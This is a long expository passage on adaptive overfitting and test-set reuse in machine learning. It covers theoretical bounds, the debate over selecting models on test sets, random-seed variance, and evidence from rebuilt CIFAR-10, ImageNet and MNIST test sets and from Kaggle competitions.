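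Other routine uses of a holdout have the same structure as choosing variables. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, lists tuning hyperparameters, deciding when to stop training and picking the members of a group of models that will vote together. The rule that Feldman and colleagues use to combine random labellings is essentially the one in AdaBoost, a standard method for building an accurate classifier out of many weak ones. A developer who applied such a method to validation scores would unknowingly be running the attack.

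### How the size of the test set has to grow

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, turned these examples into a general question. An analyst asks for the population average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as whether a model is right about an example. The analyst sees an answer, chooses the next quantity and continues for $k$ queries. We want to know how large $n$ must be for every answer to be close to the truth. At a fixed accuracy, the requirement depends on how the analyst chooses the queries and how the holder of the data answers them:

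| Queries and answers | Examples needed | Change from 1,000 to 100,000 queries, with a tolerance of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| All queries fixed in advance, exact averages | order $\log k$ | from about 2,100 to 3,000 |
| Adaptive queries, exact averages | order $k$ | from about 41,000 to 4.1 million |
| Adaptive queries, best known general methods | order $\sqrt k$ | about ten times as many |

The figures in the first row come from the union bound and hold with 95% probability. The second row gives the number of examples needed to keep the expected gain from the majority vote, with reversal, below five points. In the worst case, publishing exact scores, called the naive method, needs as many examples, up to a constant factor, as collecting a fresh test set for every query. Both requirements grow in proportion to $k$.

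The methods in the third row add random noise to each answer. Dwork and colleagues took this idea from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's record. The noise makes each answer slightly less accurate, but it hides chance features of the sample that an analyst could exploit in later queries. With many queries, these methods need far fewer examples than the naive method. Constants and the required accuracy also matter, so the naive method may well need fewer examples for a few dozen queries.

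Dwork and colleagues also found a method that can answer a number of adaptive queries nearly exponential in $n$, which is almost as good as fixing them in advance. The method takes a lot of computing time because it has to keep track of every possible record, and with only 300 yes-or-no attributes there are more possible records than atoms in the observable universe.

### Limits that apply to every method

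The majority vote works when exact scores are published. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved a limit on every practical method of answering queries. In their game, an analyst picks a distribution and a program receives $n$ examples from it. The analyst sends queries one at a time, and the program must keep every answer close to the population value. The program may add noise, round its answers or hold some examples back. The analyst can still force any efficient program to give an inaccurate answer by sending slightly more than $n^3$ queries.

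In *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered the number of queries to order $n^2$. Efficient noise-adding methods can answer about $n^2$ queries with $n$ examples, so the number cannot be lowered further except by logarithmic factors. Equivalently, answering $k$ queries requires about $\sqrt k$ examples.

The analyst wins by working out which examples the program holds. The proof uses a fingerprinting code, a tool for catching film pirates. A distributor puts a different pattern of hidden marks in each customer's copy, so that even if several customers combine their copies, the pirated version can be traced to at least one of them. In the game, the program's hidden examples are the customers and its answers are the pirated film. The program has to rely on its examples to answer accurately, and after roughly $n^2$ answers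 the analyst can identify one of them.

The analyst then leaves that example out of later queries and starts again. When only a handful of examples are left, the program estimates population averages from almost no data, and the analyst can easily find a query that it gets badly wrong. This takes about $n$ rounds of $n^2$ queries, or $n^3$ in total. Steinke and Ullman save a factor of $n$ by using an interactive code, which exposes nearly the whole sample in order $n^2$ queries. They compare it to a television company that cancels a pirate's subscription as soon as it identifies the pirate, while the series is still running.

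A query defines a value for every possible record, including those outside the sample, so the program could learn about the distribution by studying these definitions. The analyst encrypts them to prevent this. Both theorems therefore assume, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The theorems cover only efficient programs, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sample size and the number of attributes, because a program with unlimited time could break the encryption.

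Both papers also prove a version that needs no cryptography and holds even if computing power is unlimited. It applies to data with very many attributes per example, about $n^3$ in Hardt and Ullman's version and $n^2$ in Steinke and Ullman's. Such data exist in genetics, where Hardt and Ullman mention studies with hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome. For 500 patients, $n^2$ is only 250,000. If examples instead have so few attributes that the sample contains every possible record in nearly the right proportion, exact answers are safe however many queries the analyst asks.

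About $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$ examples are enough to keep $k$ answers within $\alpha$ of the truth, but it is uncertain whether that many are necessary. Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, explain that the matching lower bound covers only methods whose answers are also close to the averages in the sample. For other methods, the proven minimum is of order $\sqrt k/\alpha$, which is 20 times smaller at a tolerance of five percentage points. Lyu and Talwar made some progress towards closing this gap, but it remains open.

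These lower bounds are worst-case results, meaning that for every efficient program there is some distribution and some analyst that defeat it. The analyst in the proofs already knows the true distribution, so has nothing to learn from the data. This analyst uses encrypted queries only to expose the sample, which nobody does when tuning an image classifier. An efficient general method for answering queries therefore cannot guarantee accuracy to every possible analyst beyond about $n^2$ queries, but the theorems do not estimate the error that a particular developer will cause.

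The majority vote is less contrived, since it requires no knowledge of the distribution, but a developer still has to collect and combine many nearly worthless scores. Most developers instead try to clearly improve a model that already works, and the measured effects of their test set reuse have usually been far smaller. The game is also stricter than many uses of a test set, because the program loses if even one answer is wrong, whereas a leaderboard may only need to report the best score accurately. Allouah and Duchi's attack succeeded on real benchmarks, but they leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem.

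## The misconduct charge and the measured effect of tuning on the test set

Most developers train several networks, compare them on a holdout and publish the best one, rather than combining random labellings. The computer scientist Juyang Weng has argued since 2020 that this is misconduct and that it affects nearly all published work in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of this practice in October 2026 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that researchers may tune on the test set as long as they admit it.

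### The charge

Weng, in *On Post Selection Using Test Sets (PSUTS) in AI*, called the selection of networks on a test set "unethical". *On “Deep Learning” Misconduct* (2022) went further and alleged two kinds of misconduct. One is hiding data, because authors publish only the score of their luckiest network. The other is cheating, because authors report a "test" on examples that they had already used to choose the network. Weng does not claim that anyone did this on purpose. He compares these authors to a lottery winner who credits a technique for picking numbers but doesn't mention how many tickets he and others bought or what the average ticket won.

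The charge of cheating rests on Weng's definition of training as a process that has to deliver a finished system. A developer who has trained 10,000 networks and wants to keep five doesn't have a finished system until he has chosen them. By this definition, choosing is part of training, the examples that guided the choice are training data, and a paper that reports scores on them contains no test.

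This is right about independence, but it doesn't follow that such scores are as worthless as ordinary training scores. Training directly on the test data can bring every model to 100%. But if 10,000 finished networks are scored on 10,000 test examples, the union bound implies that, with 95% probability, all the scores are within 2.5 points of the networks' true accuracies.

As a remedy, Weng (2024), in *Misconduct in Post-Selections and Deep Learning*, asks authors to report at least the average error of all the networks they trained, and also the lowest, lower-quartile, median, upper-quartile and highest errors. This should cover hand-tuned settings as well as random starting weights. He also thinks that an independent agency should hold the test set, and that comparisons between methods are meaningless unless they account for the storage and time each used.

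### Guessing until every answer is right

Weng (2022) designed a classifier, Nearest Neighbor With Threshold, to show how little a holdout score can mean. He expected it to be useless on new data. The classifier stores all the training examples. Given a new input, it finds the most similar stored example and repeats its label if the two are close enough. Otherwise it guesses. The developer generates versions with different guesses, checks each one on the test set, and publishes the first that makes no mistakes. Weng later dropped the threshold, leaving a method that guesses the label of every test example.

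The proof that the simpler method succeeds is short. With $c$ possible labels and $n$ test examples, one version guesses everything correctly with probability $c^{-n}$. The probability that $k$ versions all fail is

$$\left(1 - c^{-n}\right)^k$$

which approaches zero as $k$ grows. A perfect version therefore turns up eventually, on any test set whose labels the developer can check.

The theorem allows the developer a "finite but unbounded" amount of time, which matters because a perfect score takes $c^n$ tries on average, where $c$ is the number of categories and $n$ the number of examples. For 20 yes-or-no questions this is about a million, which a computer can do in seconds. For the 277 development examples of RTE it is more than $10^{83}$, and for 10,000 images in ten categories it is $10^{10{,}000}$. After a more realistic 10,000 tries on those images, the best version would score about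 11.2%, compared with 10% for a typical one.

Guessing is also a very slow way to cheat. A developer who has the labels can copy them, and one who sees only exact scores can work out the labels of a yes-or-no test in about $n$ queries. So the theorem shows that a score proves nothing if we have no idea how many attempts came before it, but it doesn't estimate the inflation in a paper whose authors trained 20 networks.

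Weng uses the same classifier to argue against cross-validation. If the developer may keep guessing until the guesses for every held-out part of the data are right, the cross-validated error is also zero. He extends this argument to nested cross-validation, which uses separate parts of the data to choose a model and to measure its error. But the extension assumes that the developer can check guesses against the parts reserved for measuring. Varma and Simon repeated the whole tuning procedure without access to those parts, and nearly all of the bias disappeared.

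### The replies

Weng invited several well-known deep learning researchers to respond, and none did. Three other people replied in IEEE CDS Newsletters (2024), and all criticised the practice. The most careful reply came from Hongxiang Qiu, a biostatistician at Michigan State University. He considered an investigator who trains $k$ models, picks the one with the lowest validation error, and reports that error as if it were a test error.

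Qiu proved that the reported error is too low on average, even as an estimate of the best candidate's true error. His proof compares the chosen model with the truly best one, like the proof that the best of many test scores is too high. The bias disappears only if a single model does at least as well as all the others on practically every example. An investigator can easily check this, because one validation example on which a rival beats the chosen model rules it out.

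Qiu says explicitly that he proved only the direction of the bias, not its size. He leaves open the possibility that it shrinks to zero as the data grow. For a fixed number of models $k$ it does, because the expected excess is proportional to the standard error. He recommends that authors report $k$ and all $k$ validation errors. Weng's five positions leave out $k$, although the best score among 10,000 networks deserves much more scepticism than the best among ten.

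Weng makes a much stronger claim, which he calls the Lost Luck theorem: the network with the best validation score has the same expected error on a future test as any other trained network, so the average validation error across the networks is the best forecast of its future error. The proof starts from the fact that the mean of a list of errors is the number with the smallest total squared distance to them. It then treats all the networks as interchangeable, even if their settings differ, on the grounds that the best settings depend on random data.

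I don't think that step can be repaired.

 The choice of settings depends on random data, but the networks can still differ in quality, and their validation scores are evidence about which ones are better. Qiu gives an example in which a step size of 0.01 trains a reasonable network while all the other step sizes, such as 1,000, produce nonsense. The average error of that collection is a terrible forecast for the network that works. (Weng limits the theorem to cases where we have no further information about the networks, but validation scores are further information.)

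The formulas for models of unequal quality give the size of both errors. When true accuracy and test noise each vary by 0.3 points, the top score among 100 models overstates the winner's true accuracy by 0.53 points, and the average of all 100 understates it by the same amount. If true accuracy instead varies by a full point, the top score is 0.22 points too high and the average is 2.40 points too low. The average equals the winner's true accuracy only if all the models are equally good.

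An average also describes what someone could expect from running the training procedure once, whereas users get the particular network that the developer kept. A fresh test set can measure that network's performance directly. An average over random starting weights at least has a clear meaning, but an average over hand-tuned settings depends on which ones the developer happened to try. Including ten very bad settings would make the average worse without changing the network that anyone uses.

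### Lucky seeds

Weng's claim is closest to true for random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one small network with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard notes that a difference of this size can be an argument for publication at a selective conference. But the best seed was only 3.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 draws from a bell curve would typically be about 3.85 above it, so chance alone could explain the top score.

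On ImageNet, Picard tried 50 seeds on each of three pretrained networks. For each network, the best and worst seeds differed by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points, although its runs shared almost all their starting weights.

Researchers can benefit from lucky seeds without looking for them. Picard points out that someone who keeps tweaking a model and retesting it is also trying out seeds, even if the tweaks do nothing. Reviewers who favour high scores then select again, from more than 10,000 conference submissions a year. He suspects that many results are overstated, though he doesn't think recent progress in computer vision is all luck. He advises reporting the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over several seeds. Weng demands something similar but also alleges misconduct.

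Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested this by training a similar network 60,000 times and splitting the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

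Jordan also estimated how much the runs differ in population accuracy. If each run got each image wrong independently, at that image's own error rate, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The observed standard deviation was 0.149. The small excess variance implies that population accuracy varies by only about 0.03 points from run to run, so nearly all of a lucky seed's advantage is due to chance on that particular test set.

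In one of the replies to Weng, Xiang Wu reported a similar result on a smaller scale. Wu trained 30 networks to navigate a simulated pavement, changing only the starting weights, and the network that did best on the validation set did about average on the test set. Weng said that, as far as he knew, this was the first AI experiment to give a post-selected system a new test, but Cawley and Talbot had published such tests in 2010.

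Jordan found an exception after training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a GLUE task about whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's true accuracy varied by about 0.2 points between runs, while the larger model's varied by 2.1. Restarting the larger model several times and keeping the best run therefore produces a better model, as BERT's developers assumed. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) recommends tuning the seed like any other setting, especially for pretrained language models. He also examined 85 papers on language processing and found that more than half used seeds in risky ways, such as fixing a single seed for replicability.

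### 36,000 models, tuned both ways

Fregonara and colleagues tuned the seed together with settings that matter more, such as the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. They used CIFAR-10, three GLUE tasks (RTE, MRPC and CoLA, which is about whether sentences are grammatical) and MNIST-1D, a miniature variant of MNIST made of one-dimensional signals. On each benchmark they took eight network designs and repeated the following procedure 30 times for each:

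1. Draw new training, validation and test sets from a common pool.
2. Pick 30 combinations of settings at random and train a model with each.
3. Find the model with the highest validation score and the model with the highest test score.
4. Compare the test scores of these two models.

This came to 7,200 models per benchmark and 36,000 in all. The validation and test sets were the same size and came from the same pool, so choosing by either one produces equally good models on average. The test score of the validation-tuned model is unbiased, so the average gap between the two test scores is the selection bias in the test-tuned score. Fregonara and colleagues call this bias adaptive overfitting, but random search ignores earlier scores, so the experiment measures only the effect of picking the best of 30.

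In the table, the average gap is the mean over the eight designs, in percentage points. "Noise" is the standard deviation of the validation-tuned model's test score across the 30 repetitions.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Runs with no gap | Average gap | Designs with gap below noise | Changes in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 41% | 1.1 | 8 of 8 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 48% | 0.12 | 8 of 8 | none |
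| MRPC | 750 | 13% | 1.3 | 4 of 8 | one adjacent pair |
| RTE | 509 | 26% | 1.8 | 7 of 8 | none |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 20% | 0.6 | 8 of 8 | one adjacent pair |

In at least 90% of the runs with no gap, the same model scored best on both the validation and test sets. With 30 models, this would happen in only about 3% of runs if a good validation score were pure luck, so the result is strong evidence against the Lost Luck theorem.

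The gaps are also smaller than luck alone would produce. If 30 equally good models had independent scores, the best score would be too high by 2.04 standard errors on average, or about 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 points on RTE. The measured gaps were about a quarter of that on CIFAR-10 and somewhat under half on RTE.

Fregonara and colleagues emphasise that the gap was below the noise in 20 of the 24 cases on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and MRPC, and including the two other GLUE tasks makes this 35 of 40. This comparison makes the bias look more harmless than it is, because selection only raises scores, while noise raises some and lowers others. Each repetition also used a new test set, whereas competitors on a public benchmark share one, so some of this noise would move all their scores together. On CIFAR-10, the designs in fourth and sixth place were 0.16 points apart, not much more than the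 average bias.

The ranking results are more reassuring, because tuning all eight designs on the test set did not change the winner on any benchmark. Only two pairs of neighbouring designs swapped places, one on MRPC, where they had been 0.30 points apart, and one on CoLA, where they had been 0.14 apart. But these rankings use averages over 30 repetitions, while papers often report a single run, whose rank depends much more on chance.

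Tuning on the test set didn't make the models worse. Fregonara and colleagues retested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a harder set of 2,000 newly collected images. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% accuracy and the test-tuned models 86.12%, so the test-tuned models' advantage on the original test set had disappeared.

### Whether test tuning should become normal

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should be free to tune on the test set and should report it openly. There is a strong case for openness, since several widely used programs already select models on the data they use for testing. But treating the practice as normal is justified only under the conditions of the experiments, which real research often doesn't meet.

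It matters most that everyone tunes in the same way. If only the runner-up tuned on the test set and the other designs kept their validation-tuned scores, the runner-up would take first place on MNIST-1D, MRPC and RTE, going by the averages that Fregonara and colleagues report. On MNIST-1D, even the third-placed design could take first place this way. The leaders on CIFAR-10 and CoLA were far enough ahead to stay first. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons favour whoever tunes on the test set. If the tuning were disclosed, readers would know that the comparison was unfair, but they wouldn't know what the score would have been without tuning on the test set.

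A similar problem arises when some teams can try more models than others, even if everyone tunes on the test set. If the models are equally good and independent, the best score out of 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard errors too high, compared with 2.04 for the best out of 30. A team with more computers can therefore report a higher score without having a better model, and this part of Weng's complaint about resources is fair.

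The experiments provide little evidence about larger searches. Fregonara and colleagues repeated one of them with 100 combinations of settings, and the share of runs with no gap barely changed, from 57% to 53%. But they also enlarged the test set from about 736 examples to 10,000, which cuts the standard error by almost three quarters. The larger search and the larger test set have opposite effects on the bias, so the result doesn't show what a larger search would do on the same test set.

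Random search is also an unusually safe way to tune, because it draws every combination of settings without using the scores. A researcher who adjusts settings by hand after each result, or uses a search program that learns from earlier results, reuses the test set adaptively. Fregonara and colleagues list this as a limitation and accept that adaptive tuning could produce larger gaps. They also measured one search at a time, so their figures leave out any inflation that builds up when many groups tune on the same test set for years.

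Even under good conditions, a stable ranking doesn't make the scores accurate. A bias of 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 will rarely matter to someone who wants to know how well a model works, but 1.8 points on RTE might. The best argument for accepting this bias would be that a separate validation set uses up scarce labels. A developer with about 1,000 labelled examples to spare could choose a model more reliably by using all of them than by setting half aside for a final test. The experiments don't show whether the more reliable choice is worth the bias, because the holdouts were the same size for both ways of choosing.

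## What fresh data showed about heavily reused benchmarks

To measure how much years of tuning on the same public benchmarks have inflated scores, we need new examples that played no part in the tuning.

Fresh test data has come mainly from researchers who rebuilt or recovered test data for old image benchmarks, and from competitions whose organisers had kept part of the test set hidden. The main studies date from 2018 to 2020 and found little adaptive overfitting. Since 2024, similar studies of language models have found some large drops in score on new questions, but contamination is a more likely cause than adaptive overfitting.

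### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built the first of these new test sets. CIFAR-10's creators had taken their photographs from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under about 75,000 keywords, and many pictures remained unused. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and collected about 2,000 new images with the same keyword proportions. Because the most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", a sample that ignored keywords could have contained a different mix of aircraft.

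To build a new test set for CIFAR-10, one researcher chose candidate images by following the original instructions to student labellers, and another checked them, as CIFAR-10's creators had done. The team removed near-duplicates of the old images and ran no classifier on the new ones until the set was complete. All 30 models they then tested were less accurate on the new images than on the original test set, typically by 4 to 10 percentage points for deep networks. Retuning the usual settings recovered only about 0.6 points.

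In 2019, Recht and colleagues also built a new test set for ImageNet, using 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, and tested more models on the new CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance cannot explain drops of this size, since the sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point either way. The ImageNet drop equalled roughly five years of progress.

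Yet the old scores predicted the new ones very well. In percentage points, the best-fitting lines were

$$\text{CIFAR-10: new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7 \qquad\quad \text{ImageNet: new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

Each point of accuracy gained on the old test images went with 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 on the new ImageNet images. These slopes are the main evidence against adaptive overfitting. Later models came out of more years of tuning on the same test images, so if their higher scores had come from fitting those images, much of their lead would have disappeared on new ones and the slopes would have been below 1. The rankings also hardly changed. ImageNet's top model fell to third place, but its new accuracy of 72.2% matched the new leader's to one decimal place.

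Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were simply a little harder, which makes the drop a case of distribution shift.

### How harder images produce a slope above 1

A slope above 1 may suggest that newer models cope better with new data, but a test set that is harder for every model by the same amount can also produce it. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a classifier with skill $s$ gets an image of difficulty $\tau$ right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Averaging over all the images gives

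$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

If the new images have a higher $\mu$ and the same $\sigma$, then $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ falls by the same amount for every classifier. The last column of the table gives this fall for some of the tested models.

| Benchmark and model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Fall in $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ |
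|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model in 2019 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, a standard deep network (ResNet-110) | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best model in 2019 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

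On CIFAR-10, the drops range from 2.9 to 12.5 points, but on this scale they are nearly identical. The newer models are close to 100% accuracy, where the same increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer points, so the steep slope doesn't show that they are more robust. On ImageNet, the newer models lose slightly more than AlexNet on this scale. Recht and colleagues don't claim that this is the true explanation, but it shows that the whole pattern could arise without any adaptive overfitting.

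They also showed how easily the choice of images changes the difficulty. ImageNet's creators had paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at candidate photographs and select those that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues repeated this step and recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it. They then built three test sets from the same pool of candidates:

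| How they chose ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test set |
|---|---|---|
| The ten highest selection frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |
| Any images selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Images matched to the old test set's frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |

Although the team had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, average accuracy was 14 points higher on the easiest set than on the hardest. That gap is about as large as the range in accuracy among all the post-AlexNet networks they tested. The main results use the third set because its selection frequencies were closest to those of the original images.

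Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the slopes can't rule out overfitting that raised every model's score on the original test set by about the same amount, because this would leave the slope and the rankings unchanged. Ruling it out would take new examples from exactly the same distribution as the original ones.

### Noise in the choice of new images

In the team's own measurements, images in the third test set had an average selection frequency of 73%, compared with 71% for the old ImageNet images. The new images should therefore have been slightly easier, but accuracy on them was almost 12 points lower.

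Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this drop to an effect similar to the winner's curse. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out bad images, but the Flickr candidates still included many. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be inflated by chance for a Flickr image than for an ImageNet image with the same measurement.

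Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and the coins in the other are fair. We flip each coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads every time. Their recorded flips match those of the first pile perfectly, but they will land heads only half the time from then on.

They tested this explanation in two ways. First, they showed each new image and some of the old ones to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder to recognise. Second, they repeated the matching using the original measurements from five workers per image instead of ten. The extra noise increased the accuracy gap from 12 points to 14.

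Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker frequencies reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model of the remaining noise reduced it further, to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09.

Adaptive overfitting can explain less of the drop after this correction, because most of the drop came from how the new test set was made. But the correction weakens the argument from slopes, since the corrected slope is no longer clearly above 1. Engstrom and colleagues cannot tell how much of the remaining 3.6 points is distribution shift and how much is adaptive overfitting. A slope of 0.92, the bottom of their range, would reduce the best model's 26-point lead over AlexNet by about 2 points. So nearly all of the progress on ImageNet was real, but individual scores could have been a few points too high.

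### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST comes closer to providing fresh examples from the same distribution. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the lost digits from the original NIST scans. They adjusted the image processing until their version of the training digits matched the official one almost pixel for pixel.

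As a check, they tested a standard network, LeNet-5, on the official test digits and on their reconstruction of those same digits. Its error was 0.82% on the first and 0.81% on the second, so the reconstruction made no noticeable difference. On the recovered digits, however, every method they tried did worse:

| Method | Error on the 10,000 official digits | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits |
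|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

This looks like the kind of overfitting that Recht and colleagues could not rule out, in which every model's score drops slightly and the ranking barely changes. The best model stayed in first place, and ResNet-18 and VGG-11, which swapped places, had been only 0.04 points apart.

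Twenty-five years of reuse may not be the whole cause. If the official 10,000 digits happened to be slightly easy, every model would look a little too good on them. For LeNet-5, the two error rates differ by about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but not decisive. The other rows add less evidence than they seem to because they involve the same digits. The official digits are also not a random sample of the 60,000, since almost half of them are a consecutive run from just 48 Census Bureau employees.

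Even if reuse caused the entire difference, it added at most 0.4 points to these scores. For the better models, that is still a large share of the errors. VGG-11, for example, made over 40% more mistakes on the recovered digits. Yadav and Bottou conclude that the damage from reuse is real but "far less severe than feared", and that comparisons between models stay reliable for longer than the error rates do, because all the models are tested on the same digits.

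### Public and private scores on Kaggle

The competition website Kaggle routinely produces fresh test data. The organisers of a competition randomly divide the test examples into a public and a private part. They release all the examples without labels and don't reveal which part each belongs to. Entrants submit predictions for the whole set, but until the deadline they see only their score on the public part. The private score then decides the winner.

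If the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, so any difference between the public and private scores comes only from overfitting to the public part and from sampling error.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It focused on the 34 competitions scored by accuracy and examined them at three levels of detail.

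First, they plotted the private accuracy of every submission against its public accuracy. If overfitting were widespread, public scores would keep rising while private scores stalled. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the best-fitting line was close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. The largest competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public examples. On a yes-or-no test of that size, a majority vote over that many random labellings would score about 62%, even though its true accuracy would be 50%. No single entrant made nearly that many submissions, but the comparison shows how far ordinary competitors are from the worst case.

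Next, they looked at the top tenth of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. In two of the four largest competitions, the public and private scores still agreed closely. In a third, on predicting insurance purchases, the public scores were higher than the private ones by up to about a point. In the fourth, on speech recognition, the public scores were lower by a similar amount, which overfitting cannot explain.

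The third level was a statistical test. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues randomly divided its total number of mistakes between the public and private parts and calculated how often this produced a gap as large as the real one. Without overfitting, these frequencies, or p-values, should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In most of the cases they examined closely, too many were small. Small values were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, which is the order overfitting would produce.

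Roelofs and colleagues give two reasons for caution about this test. All submissions in a competition share one division of the data, so if many entrants use similar models, one unlucky division gives them all small p-values. And with hundreds of thousands of examples, the test detects differences too small to matter. A third reason is that choosing the top tenth by public score favours submissions that were lucky on the public examples, even if nobody adapted to them. Some mild overfitting probably occurred, mostly inflating scores by less than a point.

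### Small test sets and the outliers

Averaged over all submissions, the gap between public and private accuracy was mostly within two points in either direction and centred on zero. Five competitions had larger positive gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues set them aside as outliers:

- In a competition on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organisers had not divided the data randomly.
- One used about 4,000 test recordings of brain activity, but they came from only seven people.
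- One had a public test set of only 90 examples.
- The other two had private test sets of 209 and 100 examples.

The first is a clear case of distribution shift. In the last two, the private score is very noisy. But the theory does predict serious overfitting in the competition with 90 public examples. At 80% accuracy, a score on 90 examples has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the best score among 1,000 equally good, independent submissions would be nearly 14 points too high. With so few examples, entrants can also work out more easily which ones are public. Excluding such cases is reasonable in a study of typical competitions, but the reassuring result then applies only to large, properly divided test sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test examples, but note that a reliable recommendation needs broader evidence.

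The other 86 competitions used different scores, such as measures of how well a model ranks examples or estimates probabilities. Their plots looked similar, but Kaggle had released too little detail for Roelofs and colleagues to calculate error bars.

Kaggle's rules also discourage overfitting. Entrants know that a hidden score will decide the winner and that they will probably lose if they fit the public examples too closely. By contrast, a researcher who tunes on ImageNet's validation images publishes the score that the tuning has raised. Kaggle's results therefore come from people with a strong reason to be careful, and the same people might be less careful without one.

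*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) gives a more recent but cruder comparison. Across Kaggle's competitions over time, the average difference between an entrant's public and private scores was about 5–10% of the range of public scores. The average spiked in early 2024 because of a single competition in which nobody built a strong model. This measure doesn't separate overfitting from ordinary noise, so it doesn't confirm or overturn the 2019 result.

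### Medical-imaging competitions

A gap of less than a point can still decide a competition if the leaders are even closer together. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, examined eight Kaggle competitions on medical images, five on diagnosing disease and three on outlining structures in scans. In each, they compared the winner's lead (the difference between the best entry and the one at the edge of the top 10%) with the noise in the evaluation (the spread of the differences between public and private scores).

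In five of the eight competitions, including ones on lung cancer and schizophrenia, the noise was larger than the winner's lead. In a sixth, which involved outlining collapsed lungs, scores fell from the public to the private set by more than the winner's lead. Varoquaux and Cheplygina attribute this to overfitting, but note that a systematic fall can also come from a difference between the two datasets. The winner's lead was larger than the noise in only two of the eight competitions.

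These results are compatible with those of Roelofs and colleagues, who asked whether public scores were systematically too high. Public scores can be right on average and still be a poor guide to which of the best entries is better, which is a serious limitation for a hospital choosing between them.

Varoquaux and Cheplygina also reviewed 478 studies that used machine learning to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Studies with more patients tended to report lower accuracy. Selection bias would produce this pattern, because accuracy varies more by chance in small samples. But larger studies also include a wider variety of patients, who may be harder to diagnose, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the difference is due to selection.

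### New questions for language models

A drop on new questions is harder to interpret for language models than for CIFAR-10 classifiers, because contamination is harder to avoid. CIFAR-10's test photographs were in a separate file that developers could easily leave out of training.

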